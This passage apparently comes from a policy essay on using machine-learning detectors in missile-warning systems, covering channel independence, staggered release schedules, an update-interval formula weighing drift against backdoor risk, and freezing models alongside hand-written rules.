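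The direct sensor feeds worked as a check in 1979 because the false attack had entered at NORAD, after the sensors. Learned detectors could remove that advantage if every command post ran the same model, because all four posts could then make the same error. Displaying sensor data that hasn't passed through any learned model would preserve an independent check.

The two channels' detectors also need separate histories:

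- **Data.** Different analysts should label the infrared and radar recordings, and the developers should use different simulators. The separation can't be complete, because both sensors observe the same launches. A state that flies a missile to mislead one detector may affect the other too.
- **Teams.** No engineer, administrator or approving official should be able to change both models. Two contractors offer little protection if they use the same subcontractor to label data.
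- **Libraries.** Each channel should use a different machine-learning library and compiler. Engineers also have to check the packages underneath, because two unrelated libraries may rely on the same one for arithmetic or data compression.
- **Release dates.** Operators should never update both channels at once. If each gets an update every six months, releases could alternate every three months.

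A three-month gap between releases would have been long enough to discover the XZ Utils backdoor before it reached the second channel, but not the SolarWinds compromise. If half of all shared-pipeline compromises come to light during the gap, and operators then stop the second release, the probability that an attacker can cause a false alarm under the both-must-report rule falls from 0.0051 to about 0.0026. Until the compromise is discovered, though, the first channel can still withhold confirmation. Staggering releases also delays the second channel's update for a new missile by three months.

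### How often to update

Frequent updates keep drift small. Each release changes less, so reviewers can more easily explain a difference from the previous one, and staff get regular practice at installing and withdrawing models. Slow upgrades have caused problems for US warning computers. Hart and Goldwater found that upgrades typically took five to seven years and that equipment was usually obsolete before it entered service. GAO reported that NORAD had deferred 49 missile-warning requirements because its computers lacked capacity.

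The argument for updating rarely is that it gives attackers fewer opportunities and examiners more time with each release. A team with 1,200 hours a year for examination could spend all of them on one annual release, but only 100 on each monthly release. A long interval also gives outsiders time to discover a corrupt library before the next release includes it. The Air Force's ban on continuous delivery for nuclear-critical software reflects a similar preference for independent examination over speed.

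A rough calculation shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose operators update every $T$ months and drift adds $d$ to the miss rate each month. Each update has a probability $u$ of introducing a backdoor that can hide every missile, and it takes $L$ months for someone to find and remove it. Ignoring examination time, the average miss rate from drift and sabotage is approximately

$$\frac{dT}{2} + \frac{uL}{T},$$

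which is lowest when

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2uL}{d}}.$$

If $d$ is 0.5 percentage points, $u$ is 1 in 1,000 and $L$ is nine months, the best interval is about 1.9 months. If drift is ten times slower, the best interval is six months. Because the formula takes a square root, a tenfold error in any one input changes the interval by a factor of only about three.

The formula weights all misses equally, but a backdoor that hides a whole salvo is worse than the same average number of scattered misses. If operators give sabotage 100 times as much weight, the best interval in the first example rises from 1.9 to 19 months. Choosing the interval is therefore partly a policy judgement, like choosing the alarm threshold.

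The formula also assumes that each update carries the same risk, however long it has been since the last one. That is plausible for a corrupt engineer or a compromised compiler, but less plausible for a state that poisons the data with its own test flights, because a yearly update would include a whole year of those flights. Updating less often therefore offers little protection against that kind of poisoning.

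The third option is to freeze the learned model and run a hand-written algorithm beside it. Without retraining, new data can't poison the model, and examiners can study the same file for years. When a new type of missile appears, engineers can add a rule for it to the hand-written algorithm, and reviewers can read the change.

The conventional algorithm could also limit the harm from a backdoor already in the frozen model. For example, it could show operators every track above a set brightness and acceleration, whatever score the learned model gives it. The backdoor could then hide only tracks that fall below either threshold. However, operators would see more false alarms. An attacker who obtained a copy of the model could also keep looking for weaknesses, which would remain because the model is never retrained.

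Freezing a model makes most sense for a sensor that will change little for many years, such as a ground radar. It suits the planned low-orbit satellites poorly, because their sensors may change with each new batch. For these satellites, operators could reasonably compromise by keeping the conventional algorithm as a permanent check and retraining the learned model when the sensors change or when measured drift for any missile type passes a set limit. They would also need a rehearsed emergency procedure for a new missile that appears between planned updates, with the same two-person approval and at least a short parallel run. Without such a procedure, they would have to either wait for the next release or waive the controls.
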